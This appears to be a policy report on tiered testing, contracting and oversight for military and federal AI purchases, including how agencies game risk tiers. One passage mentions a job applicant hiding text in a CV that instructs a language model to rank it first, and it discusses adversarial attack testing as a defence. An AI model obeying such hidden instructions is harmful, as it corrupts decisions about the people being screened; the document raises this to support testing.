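Even the spare-parts forecaster needs a statement of use, because without one, nobody can tell later whether its use has changed. One page is enough to record that the forecaster recommends peacetime stock levels and that a supply officer approves each order. The security scan also starts in Tier 1, because a harmless tool may share a network with dangerous ones.

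Tier 2 is the first tier to require separate error rates for each kind of mistake, because mistakes begin to harm individuals there and one kind usually harms them more than another. It is also the first to require a trial with real users. Analysts may use the report sorter in ways its designers never considered, such as reading only the first page of the list.

A list of components becomes worth requiring in Tier 3. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, proposes a standard version called an AI bill of materials. It would describe the model, its data and how the developer trained it, and list any ready-made models inside it and the software it relies on. It would also include the results of attack tests and the government's rights to each part. If researchers find a hidden flaw in a popular language model, an office with such a list can quickly identify which of its tools contain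 that model. Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, would attach the list to every model that one service passes to another, however minor its use. That seems burdensome for a stock forecaster from a small supplier, although a vendor that already keeps the list could provide it with little extra work.

The tester should be more independent when more of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. If the forecaster performs badly, the supply command pays for the surplus parts, so it has a reason to test honestly, but a program office loses little when the recruitment screener turns away a good applicant. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, or outside evaluators they trust, because getting an assurance from a supplier doesn't verify it. At every tier, the tester should use data that the vendor has never seen. The Pentagon's manual on testing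 AI already requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, according to Courtney.

Higher tiers require a more senior approving official for a similar reason. A program manager can accept the risk of wasting the program's money, but should not be able to accept a risk to civilians' lives on behalf of the whole service. Directive 3000.09 applies the same principle by requiring senior review of some autonomous weapons.

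How often the buyer checks a system depends on how fast harm can build up. The screener handles about 1,700 applicants a month, so with yearly checks, a fault could affect about 20,000 people before anyone looked. If human review has lowered a purchase from Tier 3 to Tier 2, the buyer should keep the monthly checks and repeat the planted-error test, because the lower tier depends on the reviewers catching errors.

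### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A buyer who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

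*p ≈ 3/n*

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To choose a row, the buyer has to decide how many uncaught errors a year it could tolerate. The earlier estimate of uncaught errors then works in reverse:

*tolerated error rate = tolerated uncaught errors a year ÷ (decisions a year × share of errors not caught)*

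The tolerances below are invented.

| Purchase | Decisions a year | Tolerated uncaught errors | Share caught | Tolerated error rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts forecaster | 100,000 | 1,500 a year | 50% | 3% | 100 |
| Recruitment screener, little review | 20,000 | 50 a year | 10% | 0.28% | 1,080 |
| Recruitment screener, full review | 20,000 | 50 a year | 95% | 5% | 60 |
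| Target-nomination tool | 1,000 | One in ten years | Not counted | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Autonomous interceptor | 50 | One in ten years | None | 0.2% | 1,500 |

Good human review reduces the screener's test from 1,080 trials to 60. The office should still run more than 60, because 60 trials would include only a handful of applicants from any one group. Review does not reduce the test for the target-nomination tool, because a busy week could remove most of the benefit of review.

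Requiring a test with no failures is harsh for a tool that everyone expects to make some mistakes. A tool that fails once in 200 cases has half the failure rate that a 1 per cent standard allows, yet it has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. The buyer can allow for this with a larger test, since about 475 trials with one failure, or 630 with two, also support a failure rate of 1 per cent. The buyer can test the forecaster more simply by replaying 1,000 past orders and counting the mistakes. If it gets 20 wrong, its true error rate is probably below 3 per cent.

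The buyer has to fix the number of trials and permitted failures before the test begins. Otherwise a vendor can keep testing until it gets a run with no failures and report only that one. If a tool's true failure rate is 1 per cent, a vendor that runs 20 separate tests of 300 trials has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one such run.

### When clean trials mislead

The 3/*n* rule assumes that conditions in the field resemble those in the test. Suppose the target-nomination tool passes 3,000 trials on clear summer images, but a tenth of the images in use show snow. If it fails on 20 per cent of the snowy ones, its overall failure rate is at least 2 per cent, or 20 times the 0.1 per cent upper limit the test seemed to support, and testing on more summer images would not reveal the problem.

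The tester has to list the conditions that matter, such as season, terrain and type of sensor, and run enough trials in each. Supporting a 1 per cent rate in each of five conditions takes 1,500 trials. The approval should cover only those conditions, and the software should warn the operator when an image falls outside them.

Three hundred images may also count as far fewer independent trials. If they come from ten flights, with 30 near-identical frames from each, a tool that gets one frame right will probably get the next one right. A rough correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of frames from each flight and *r* is the correlation between their results. With *m* at 30 and *r* at 0.5, the 300 images count as about 19 independent trials, which is only enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 15 per cent.

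An enemy who can choose which cases the tool sees causes a worse problem. Suppose one pattern of camouflage netting in a thousand makes the tool mistake a missile launcher for a bus. Random testing may never include that pattern, but an enemy who discovers it will put it on every launcher. Civilian tools have adversaries too, such as a job applicant who could hide text in a CV instructing a language model to rank that CV first.

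Attack testing, in which specialists try to make the system fail, provides the evidence for this danger. Courtney points out that neither the fiscal 2026 defence act nor the Pentagon's AI testing manual makes attack testing a formal stage of model testing, so a system could pass its performance tests and still be easy to fool. He would require it for every AI purchase. That would be thorough, but there are probably too few specialists to attack every stock forecaster, so the ladder requires it starting in Tier 3.

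If specialists try to fool a system and fail, the buyer knows only that those specialists could not do it in the time they had. The result also goes out of date. Goussac and Boulanin cite experience in Ukraine, where opponents can, within months, develop countermeasures that cancel an AI system's advantage.

For a Tier 4 purchase, the office brings the evidence together in an *assurance case*, which Kapusta and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. For the target-nomination tool, the office might divide the main claim, that the tool is fit for its defined use, into four smaller ones:

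- **Accuracy:** The tool wrongly nominates fewer than one target in 1,000 under the approved conditions. The evidence is 3,000 clean trials spread across those conditions.
- **Scope:** It refuses images from other conditions. Testers feed it snow, smoke and a damaged sensor.
- **Deception:** Specialists with a month and a copy of the model found no cheap way to fool it.
- **Control:** Staff can stop a nomination before it reaches a weapon. An exercise shows how long that takes.

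The first claim falls short of the tolerance in the table. Showing that the tool meets that tolerance would take 30,000 trials, and few commands will have that many past targets whose true nature somebody has confirmed. With 3,000, the office can rule out only an error rate above 0.1 per cent, which could still mean one wrong nomination a year. The approving official should see that figure and decide whether to accept it, limit the tool to easier targets or reject the tool. Kapusta and colleagues set no pass marks for such a case, so the buyer has to set them.

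If each live shot of the interceptor costs $1 million, 30 shots cost $30 million and, even with no failures, show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10 per cent. A simulator can supply thousands more trials, but their results are only as reliable as the simulator. Live shots are most useful for checking the simulator's accuracy, so testers should record its prediction before each shot.

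### Contract terms that make testing possible

A buyer can run these tests only if the contract requires the vendor to provide more than the software. The default guidance gives limited help with writing such a contract. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary AI program and an ordinary software program through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found weak or missing directions on managing training data, tracing model versions, deciding when to retrain and dealing with declining performance. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but a program office has to find them and turn them into contract terms itself.

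*Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, is a useful start. It covers documentation, usage rights, access for auditing and data formats that avoid tying the buyer to one vendor. It also prompts the office and the vendor to set aside money for monitoring, retraining, user training and retiring the system. Without that money, the buyer may have no one to monitor the tool, even with the right to do so.

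The contract should name who may test the system, including outside laboratories, and let them report bad results to the approving official. This matters most for commercial products. Courtney notes that commercial licences can restrict software to particular programs, users or environments, which could keep out another service's test team. The vendor should also promise not to train its model on the buyer's test cases.

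Logs need to record the input, the output, the model version and what the person did next. For the report sorter, that includes the order in which all 600 reports appeared, because the most harmful mistake may be ranking a warning 580th. The buyer should hold its own copy of the logs, in a format it can read without the vendor's software.

The requirement that vendors give notice of model changes starts in Tier 1 because many vendors update their software remotely, and a test result applies only to the version tested. In a memo of January 9, 2026, as Courtney describes it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for vendors' latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of public release. That schedule makes sense for an office assistant, but for a Tier 3 or Tier 4 tool, the contract should let the buyer keep the old model, with security fixes, until the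 new one has passed its tests.

An incident clause has to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and cover other customers' incidents. If an allied army uses the same targeting software and it misidentifies ambulances, the vendor should tell the buyer within, say, 72 hours. The contract should also settle who investigates and who pays. The checklist recommends agreeing on this for each type of failure.

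Paying in stages gives the vendor a reason to cooperate after signing. For the $2 million target-nomination tool, the buyer could pay 20 per cent when it receives the documents and test access, 40 per cent when the tool passes the independent test, and the rest over the tool's first year in use if monitoring finds no serious problem. Smaller vendors may need more of the money early, so a buyer could pay them separately for supporting the tests.

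An exit clause lets the buyer stop using a system that fails. It needs to cover the return of data, a period of continued support and access to old logs. A command that depends on one vendor's tool for every target list will find it hard to switch the tool off, even if the contract allows it, so the command should also practise working without the tool.

Hegseth's memo also calls for "any lawful use" language in future AI contracts. Such a clause can stop a vendor from vetoing a lawful military use, but it also leaves one less chance for someone to notice that an office assistant is about to be used to help choose targets. The buyer can add a clause requiring the vendor to provide the test access and logs for a higher tier whenever the system is moved to a use in that tier, at a price agreed in advance.

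### Model clauses and standards

Buyers can take some of these terms from the EU's model contract clauses, updated in 2025, which come in a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The full version consists largely of promises by the supplier to meet the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, logs and human oversight. It would suit a Tier 3 purchase such as the screener, and the lighter version would suit Tier 2. Neither covers payment, intellectual property or liability, so the buyer has to find terms for staged payment elsewhere. The 2025 text also predates the Digital Omnibus, so a buyer should check its references to the Act.

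IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineering association IEEE, focuses more on the buying process. It guides public buyers through defining the problem, evaluating vendors and their products, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards. An office that has never bought AI would learn more from the standard than from a set of contract clauses, but would still need the clauses. It makes sense to use both, because well-written clauses are of little use if nobody has worked out what problem the tool should solve.

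Among US proposals, Courtney's comes closest to a ladder of scrutiny. A joint board would certify models in three tiers, so that each service no longer had to start again:

1. Low-risk office AI gets an automated check within 72 hours.
2. A model for mission support that one service has certified gets a 15-day review before another service uses it.
3. Safety-critical AI needs a full assurance case, which a joint authority would judge.

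| Purchase | Tier on the ladder | Likely tier under Courtney's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts forecaster | 1 | 2, as logistics |
| Recruitment screener | 3 | Perhaps 1, as administrative automation |
| Report sorter | 2 or 3 | 2, as an intelligence aid |
| Target-nomination tool | 4 | 3, the highest |
| Autonomous interceptor | 4 | 3, the highest |

Unlike Directive 3000.09, the proposal puts the targeting tool in the top tier whether or not it counts as part of a weapon. The 72-hour limit would also prevent long delays for harmless tools. But Courtney sorts tools mainly by function, so the screener could get less scrutiny than the forecaster. An automated scan might confirm that the screener is secure and fast without revealing that it rejects good applicants.

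Courtney also proposes a "Joint Deployment Rights" clause, which would let every part of the department use, modify, test and redeploy a model that one part has bought. He accepts that it would drive away some vendors. The right to test is probably worth losing those vendors in Tiers 3 and 4. The right to redeploy needs more care, because a model that works well on one service's data may fail on another's.

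### The case for speed

The main objection to this scrutiny is that it takes time, and delays can kill people in a war. If soldiers die because a drone that resists jamming arrived six months late, investigators are unlikely to trace their deaths to a test schedule. Deaths from a faulty drone are much easier to count, so officials may be too cautious.

Hegseth's January memo makes the US administration's case that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also complains of the "lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies".

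Ukraine is the strongest example. Goussac and Boulanin describe how it turned to cheap drones because it was short of tanks and artillery, and to AI guidance because Russian jamming cut the drones' links to their pilots. Units can buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. Products reportedly must pass a legal and ethical review first, though few details are public. The United States and the United Kingdom have also set shorter schedules. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and British policy allows at most three years for a digital programme.

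Measured delays are harder to find. Courtney reports that approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months, and that the Army needs a separate assessment for each setting, from an office cloud to a device in the field. Those months include queues and paperwork as well as tests, and he doesn't separate them, so the figures are good evidence that approval is slow but don't show how much time a buyer would save by testing less. He also acknowledges as a limitation that he doesn't estimate the cost of his own scheme.

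A rough calculation can help a commander decide whether to wait for tests to finish. Suppose an interceptor would save three lives a month and its remaining tests would take four months, so waiting would lose 12 lives. If the tests have a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise bring down an airliner with 150 people aboard, they would save 15 lives on average, which narrowly justifies the wait. If the interceptor would save six lives a month, waiting would lose 24 lives, and the commander should field it sooner.

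These numbers are guesses, and an official who wants to skip a test can easily choose convenient ones. But the calculation shows that the objection is sometimes right, and that the amount of testing should depend on how urgent the need is. It also leaves out a better option, in which the commander switches the interceptor on only at a base far from any air route while testing continues. That would save many of the lives and avoid most of the danger.

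### What a buyer can shorten

Reusing evidence saves the most time when two offices buy similar tools. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy currently doesn't have to read the Air Force's results. It could accept the security tests and training records for any parts that stay the same, and run new trials only on its own turbines. Kapusta and colleagues similarly suggest combining existing safety and cybersecurity evidence into one assurance case, so a developer doesn't repeat the work for each office.

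Automated tests can run overnight. In November 2025 the British defence ministry launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena. According to Goussac and Boulanin, it compares models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Preparing the test cases is slower, because somebody has to establish the right answer to each one. A service that keeps a secret, well-labelled collection of cases can test the next vendor's tool much faster than the first.

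The buyer can also field a system in stages. British policy is to deliver a minimum usable version quickly and improve it with experience. For a decision support system, the safest first stage is to run it alongside the existing process without letting anyone act on its output. At 1,000 nominations a year, the targeting tool would produce 300 trials in under four months. In a war that brought 1,000 nominations a week, it would produce them in about two days, although checking whether each nomination was right would take longer. The next stage might limit use to one unit, one region and one type of target.

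Some parts of testing are hard to shorten. A buyer can cut a test from 300 trials to 30, but a result with no failures then supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, not 1 per cent. Testing performance in snow in July requires a simulator or old images. It may take a year to learn whether the applicants a screening system chose became good soldiers. Testers who attack a system need time to find weaknesses its designers missed. The vendor also can't replace the independent tester just because it is available sooner.

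The Barrier Removal Board could waive a test required only by department policy. If the contract also ties a payment to that test, the program office still has a financial reason to run it even after a waiver.

### Who will run the tests

Tier 4 depends on independent testers, and the Pentagon has been cutting the office that oversees them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink, on the grounds that it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the order could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

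GAO lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. An August 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which cites the same audit, gives a higher starting figure of 126. The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programs to 173. On GAO's count, the number of programs per civilian post still rose from about three to nearly four. These ratios exclude military staff and the contractors whose support the order ended. When the contractors' work stopped, the office lost access to a central store of test data for about two months.

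Funding for operational testing could fall further in the next budget. The Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) requests $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal 2027 in its research budget, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), down from $336.1 million in 2026. The total for research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion, so the test account's share would fall from about 16 cents in every $100 to about 3 cents. Congress has not yet set the final amount, and the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties.

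The office already oversees few of the programs that move fastest. Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 for more oversight of "middle tier" programs, which follow a route for rapid prototyping and fielding. By February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programs, according to the letter.

Buyers have also lost a source of evidence. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the office removed its public annual reports from its website in 2026. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money. But a program office considering a weapon similar to one in those reports can no longer simply look up how the earlier weapon performed, and may have to pay to rediscover its faults.

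Most of the five purchases would never have reached this office, so their buyers need testers from elsewhere. A service's own test units could test the Tier 4 systems, and a trusted outside laboratory could test some in Tier 3, as long as the buyer pays it and receives the results directly. The program office should reserve testers before it invites bids, because a vendor will press for approval as soon as it is ready to deliver. If no independent tester is available, the program office can limit a Tier 4 tool to uses that belong in a lower tier. For example, the target-nomination tool could sort old images for training exercises until a tester is available.

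## How tier boundaries are gamed, and how a buyer can tell

The program office usually proposes the tier, and each higher tier adds expense and months of delay. The vendor also benefits from a lower tier, because the sale closes sooner and fewer people examine the product. These interests can affect the choice even if nobody lies, because when a case could reasonably go either way, the people who would pay for the extra tests will tend to find the argument for skipping them more convincing.

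### When downgrading pays

Suppose the recruitment screener belongs in Tier 3, and the separate test team and monthly checks would cost $400,000 more than Tier 2 requires. If the office wrongly proposes Tier 2, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone finds out, and being found out would cost the office $2 million. The expected penalty is 5 per cent of $2 million, or $100,000, so the office comes out $300,000 ahead on average. In general, downgrading pays if:

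*extra cost of the higher tier > chance of detection × penalty*

The chance of detection has to reach 20 per cent ($400,000 ÷ $2 million) to remove the gain. If it stayed at 5 per cent, the penalty would have to rise to $8 million.

A government office may face a penalty smaller than $2 million. If an office that is caught only has to do the skipped work, its penalty is the $400,000 it would have paid anyway, and downgrading saves money on average unless detection is certain. A forced pause is a larger penalty, because the office also loses the use of the tool while it catches up on the tests.

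The calculation assumes that an office cares only about its budget, which is unfair to most officials. It is more useful for predicting which way doubtful cases will go than for estimating how many people cheat.

### Calling a decisive output advisory

An agency can keep a tool out of OMB's high-impact class by arguing that its output is not a principal basis for any serious decision.

The best public record of such arguments is the yearly inventory in which US civilian agencies list their AI uses. One category covers uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agency has determined are not. It includes ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security reasons that the tool's outputs "are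 limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for any significant decision. The published reason doesn't make clear whether the software only tidies addresses that officers already have, in which case the department may be right, or finds the addresses itself, in which case it could determine where officers go.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives a similar reason for a Palantir system that handles information about the parents of children separated from their families, describing it as "narrowly focused on extracting key data points". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out* that such justifications are only two sentences long.

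Case files can show whether a tool's output is decisive. Under OPM's hiring guidance, an output counts as a principal basis if the official's recorded reasons restate the software's without an independent check. A buyer can compare the two sets of reasons for 50 of the recruitment screener's rejections. If 45 match almost word for word, the tool is probably making the decisions.

### Splitting one system into low-tier parts

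A reviewer who classifies each purchase separately may never see the whole system. A vendor could sell a target-nomination tool as three products: an image labeller, a database that matches labels to map coordinates, and a module that sorts lists. Each would look like office software on its own. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat modules as one system if they influence a decision together, but a buyer outside the EU may have no such rule.

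The sign that a purchase has been split to game the tiers is a part that has no obvious use without the others. The parts may also share a vendor, a data feed and a delivery date. Before assigning a tier to any part, the buyer should ask where its output goes next.

The opposite practice, grouping several uses into one entry, can be innocent. Hysen (2024), who was then DHS's chief AI officer, explains in *AI at DHS* that the department merged two cybersecurity entries because they used similar technology for similar work and went through the same tests. A merger is legitimate if one set of evidence covers every use in the group.

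### Describing the intended use instead of the actual one

Classification usually starts from a description that the program office or vendor writes. Directive 3000.09 even defines semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do. An office can therefore lower the tier by leaving the most consequential function out of the description.

Two HHS inventory entries show how hard this is to judge from outside. The department receives hundreds of forms a day about the safety of children released from its care. In 2024 it listed an AI tool that would review the forms and recommend which ones staff should handle first, and it classed the tool as safety-impacting. FedScoop found a very similar entry in the 2025 inventory, under a new title, that didn't mention prioritisation. HHS classed this one as not high-impact.

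A lower class might be justified if HHS removed the ranking function, but if staff still handle the forms in an order the software suggests, only the description has changed. To check, a buyer can ask a staff member to open the tool and show how they used it the day before, then compare that with the description. Training slides and logs are also useful, because people write them for users, not reviewers.

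### Staying a pilot or prototype

OMB exempts limited pilots from its minimum practices, which gives agencies an incentive to label a system a pilot. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) adds a smaller incentive by requiring agencies to fill in the safeguard fields only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

In July 2026, three months after the deadline for those practices, DHS updated its inventory. It moved a high-impact tool for capturing and analysing licence plates from deployed back to pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department gave no reason and removed the safeguard entries, all of which had been marked "in-progress". Immigration and Customs Enforcement might have shrunk the programme to a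 real trial, but the inventory contains no evidence of this.

Stage labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. The same update showed that a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, but the January inventory still listed it as pre-deployment.

A genuine pilot has an end date, a cap on users and a question it is meant to answer. A pilot that has run past its end date, or that most of the workforce uses, is a deployed system. Passing off a deployed system as a pilot is harder for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 treats a prototype sent into operational use as fielded.

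### Adjusting scores near a cut-off

When a scoring scheme has sharp cutoffs, a small change in the answers can move a system to a lower tier. In Canada's questionnaire, a system with 87 of the 169 risk points scores 51 per cent and falls in Level III. If the department changes one answer and lowers the total by three points, the score drops to 50 per cent and the system moves to Level II, where software may make the final decision. The department can also use the credit for safeguards to get below the cutoff.

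Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied the same behaviour in ordinary purchasing. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* examines a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts below certain values. After the reform, contracts clustered just below those values. Those contracts were also more likely to go to companies with anonymous owners, which careful budgeting would not easily explain.

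A buyer with enough past assessments can run a similar check. If nobody adjusted the scores, roughly as many systems should land just above a cut-off as just below it. If an auditor finds 22 systems within three points of the cut-off, with 18 below and four above, a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would happen by chance about once in 460 times.

This can show that adjustment is common, but not which of the 18 offices did it or whether any of them did anything wrong. An office that added a real safeguard to qualify for the lower level did what the scheme is meant to encourage. Earlier drafts of the questionnaire help distinguish these offices from those that only changed their answers. If an answer changed and the system didn't, the office should have to explain why.

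### Relying on waivers

A waiver lets an office admit that a system belongs in the higher tier and still skip some of the work. The signs of abuse are repeated renewals, identical wording for unrelated systems, and waivers that always cover the same expensive test.

Federal agencies seem to use few waivers. Hysen issued none for deployed systems in 2024, and FedScoop found few around the April 2026 deadline. This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks, because an office that wants to avoid work will usually prefer a downgrade. A waiver requires a report to OMB and yearly recertification. To downgrade a use, an official writes one justification that it was never high-impact, and the duties no longer apply unless somebody reopens the question.

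### Buying through a general software licence

An office that already licenses a chatbot can start using it for serious work without making a purchase that would trigger a review. M-25-22 excludes many common commercial products, and OMB lets agencies report 20 widespread uses of commercial AI, such as summarising long reports and drafting documents, once for the whole agency. A high-impact use still needs its own entry, but someone has to notice the use before the agency can report it.

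The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which clinicians used to help write patient records. VA had classed a different tool, which listens to appointments and drafts the clinical notes, as high-impact, but not the chat tools. VA's Office of Inspector General criticised this omission in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

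The investigators reviewed 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal discussion channel and found that 79 were clinical, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). Staff chose which prompts to post, so we can't infer from these figures what share of all chatbot use was clinical, but they are good evidence that clinical use wasn't rare. VA had no way to tell afterwards which notes had been written with the chatbots, which would make it hard to trace an error to them.

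A VA official had said that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions. VA still agreed with the recommendation to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact and require safeguards.

This case looks more like inattention than gaming, because the purchase came before the use and nobody had to misdescribe anything. It is the problem most likely to grow. An OMB official said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. A buyer can look for heavy use in offices that make decisions about people or targets, and ask the staff there what they type into the chatbot.

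### What the federal inventory shows

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register that AI Analytics rebuilt from OMB's data file, lists 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Agencies classed 445 of them, about 12 per cent, as high-impact, and another 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. A search of OMB's file for "high-impact" returns 555 uses because the phrase appears in both categories.

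Other counts agree on the total numbers of uses and high-impact uses but differ on growth. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds a 69 per cent rise from 2024 across 41 agencies, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports a 105 per cent rise across 56. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so it offers only indirect evidence about military purchases.

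| Agency | AI uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Differences in mission explain part of this. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research because its safety standards for human spaceflight are strict. HHS's case is harder to explain, because OMB's definition specifically includes effects on human health and safety. The department didn't answer reporters' questions.

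A more direct measure is how often an agency rebuts the presumption. Agencies across the government rebutted it for 110 of the 555 uses in the two categories, or 20 per cent. HHS did so for 13 of 15. In its January 2026 inventory, DHS did so for 46 of 97 active uses, or 47 per cent. These rates are approximate because some high-impact uses may never have been on OMB's presumed list.

VA rebutted none, which doesn't necessarily mean the department is strict. An agency can rebut a presumption only for a use it has recognised as falling under that presumption, so zero rebuttals can also mean that nobody checked whether the presumption applied. The inspector general found VA clinicians using unclassified chatbots.

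Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had previously marked as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept the equivalent status and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Only eight uses moved up. In more than half of the downgrades, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

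Random mistakes should have produced far more upgrades than that, because many more uses started in the lower class. But the definition also changed between the two years, so the imbalance doesn't prove that agencies were avoiding work. Several agencies later removed high-impact labels around the April 2026 deadline, when keeping them began to require more work, and that timing is more suspicious.

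Before that deadline, an agency could accept the high-impact label and still do little. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Hansen reported for MeriTalk that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment when the inventory came out. An agency may have done the work and left the field blank. But if the higher tier isn't enforced, agencies have no reason to downgrade their uses, so a low rate of downgrading is little evidence of honesty.

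### Errors that benefit nobody

Some of the inventory's faults come from plain disorganisation. In 2023 GAO compared the inventories of 20 agencies with the federal instructions and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Two agencies had listed tools they later decided were not AI.

GAO's 2026 audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is more detailed because the auditors could see the agency's internal list of 126 active uses. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the tool would benefit the agency. GAO also found that the list omitted several AI tools contracted to help build criminal cases. A project to spot possible insider threats began in November 2022 but wasn't added to the list until June 2025. Officials blamed changing requirements and slow communication within the agency.

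An office gains nothing by leaving out its own tool's benefits, so those gaps are probably due to carelessness. The missing criminal-case tools are more worrying because that kind of use would attract scrutiny, but an agency this disorganised could have lost track of them. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

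Buyers have reason to distrust any check that relies on the list alone. The Agriculture Department's inspector general warned that relying mainly on self-reporting for governance can create a "false sense of security", as quoted in FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. Contracts, invoices and network logs can reveal tools that nobody reported.

### New York City's hiring law

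New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to judge whether it covers their hiring tools. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools have had to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants, but only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They found no audit report for about 95 per cent of the employers, but the paper doesn't conclude that all of these employers broke the law. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without an audit uses no relevant tool, decided in good faith that its tool fell outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

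Nearly all of the published audits reported results that passed a common rule-of-thumb test for possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have found a reason why the law didn't apply to them. If the city had required employers to publish a short statement whenever they decided a tool was out of scope, the investigators could at least have counted the statements and checked a few.

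### Telling gaming from ambiguity and justified exemption

Some exemptions are clearly justified. Hysen describes a tool that checks whether an immigrant's uploaded photo is good enough to print on a work permit and warns the applicant if it isn't. OMB's 2024 rules presumed that the tool affected rights because it uses biometrics in an immigration service. But the applicant can ignore the warning, and the tool has no effect on whether the permit is granted.

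DHS's border surveillance towers are a harder case. Their software distinguishes people from animals and vehicles, and agents review every alert before acting. Hysen concluded that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision affecting rights. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* objects that the tool's whole purpose is to start a chain of events that ends with people in detention.

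The two sides are partly answering different questions. If the software mistakes a deer for a person, the agent who checks the image sees a deer, so the direct harm is small. Missing a person who needed rescue would be more serious. Just Security's stronger point is that the surveillance operation as a whole could harm people even if the software never made a mistake, and a tier based on the consequences of errors isn't designed to measure that harm.

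Hysen took two steps that make the exemption easier to trust, because an office that was only trying to avoid work would have little reason to take either. He wrote down what would change his mind, such as a model that predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or alerts that sent agents out without human review. He also told the border agency to follow the minimum practices despite the exemption.

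Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the rule's phrase "principal basis" may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

Most of the evidence above fits more than one explanation:

| Finding | Innocent explanation | What would help settle it |
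|---|---|---|
| An agency reports very few high-impact uses | Most of its AI is still in research | A random sample of its deployed tools |
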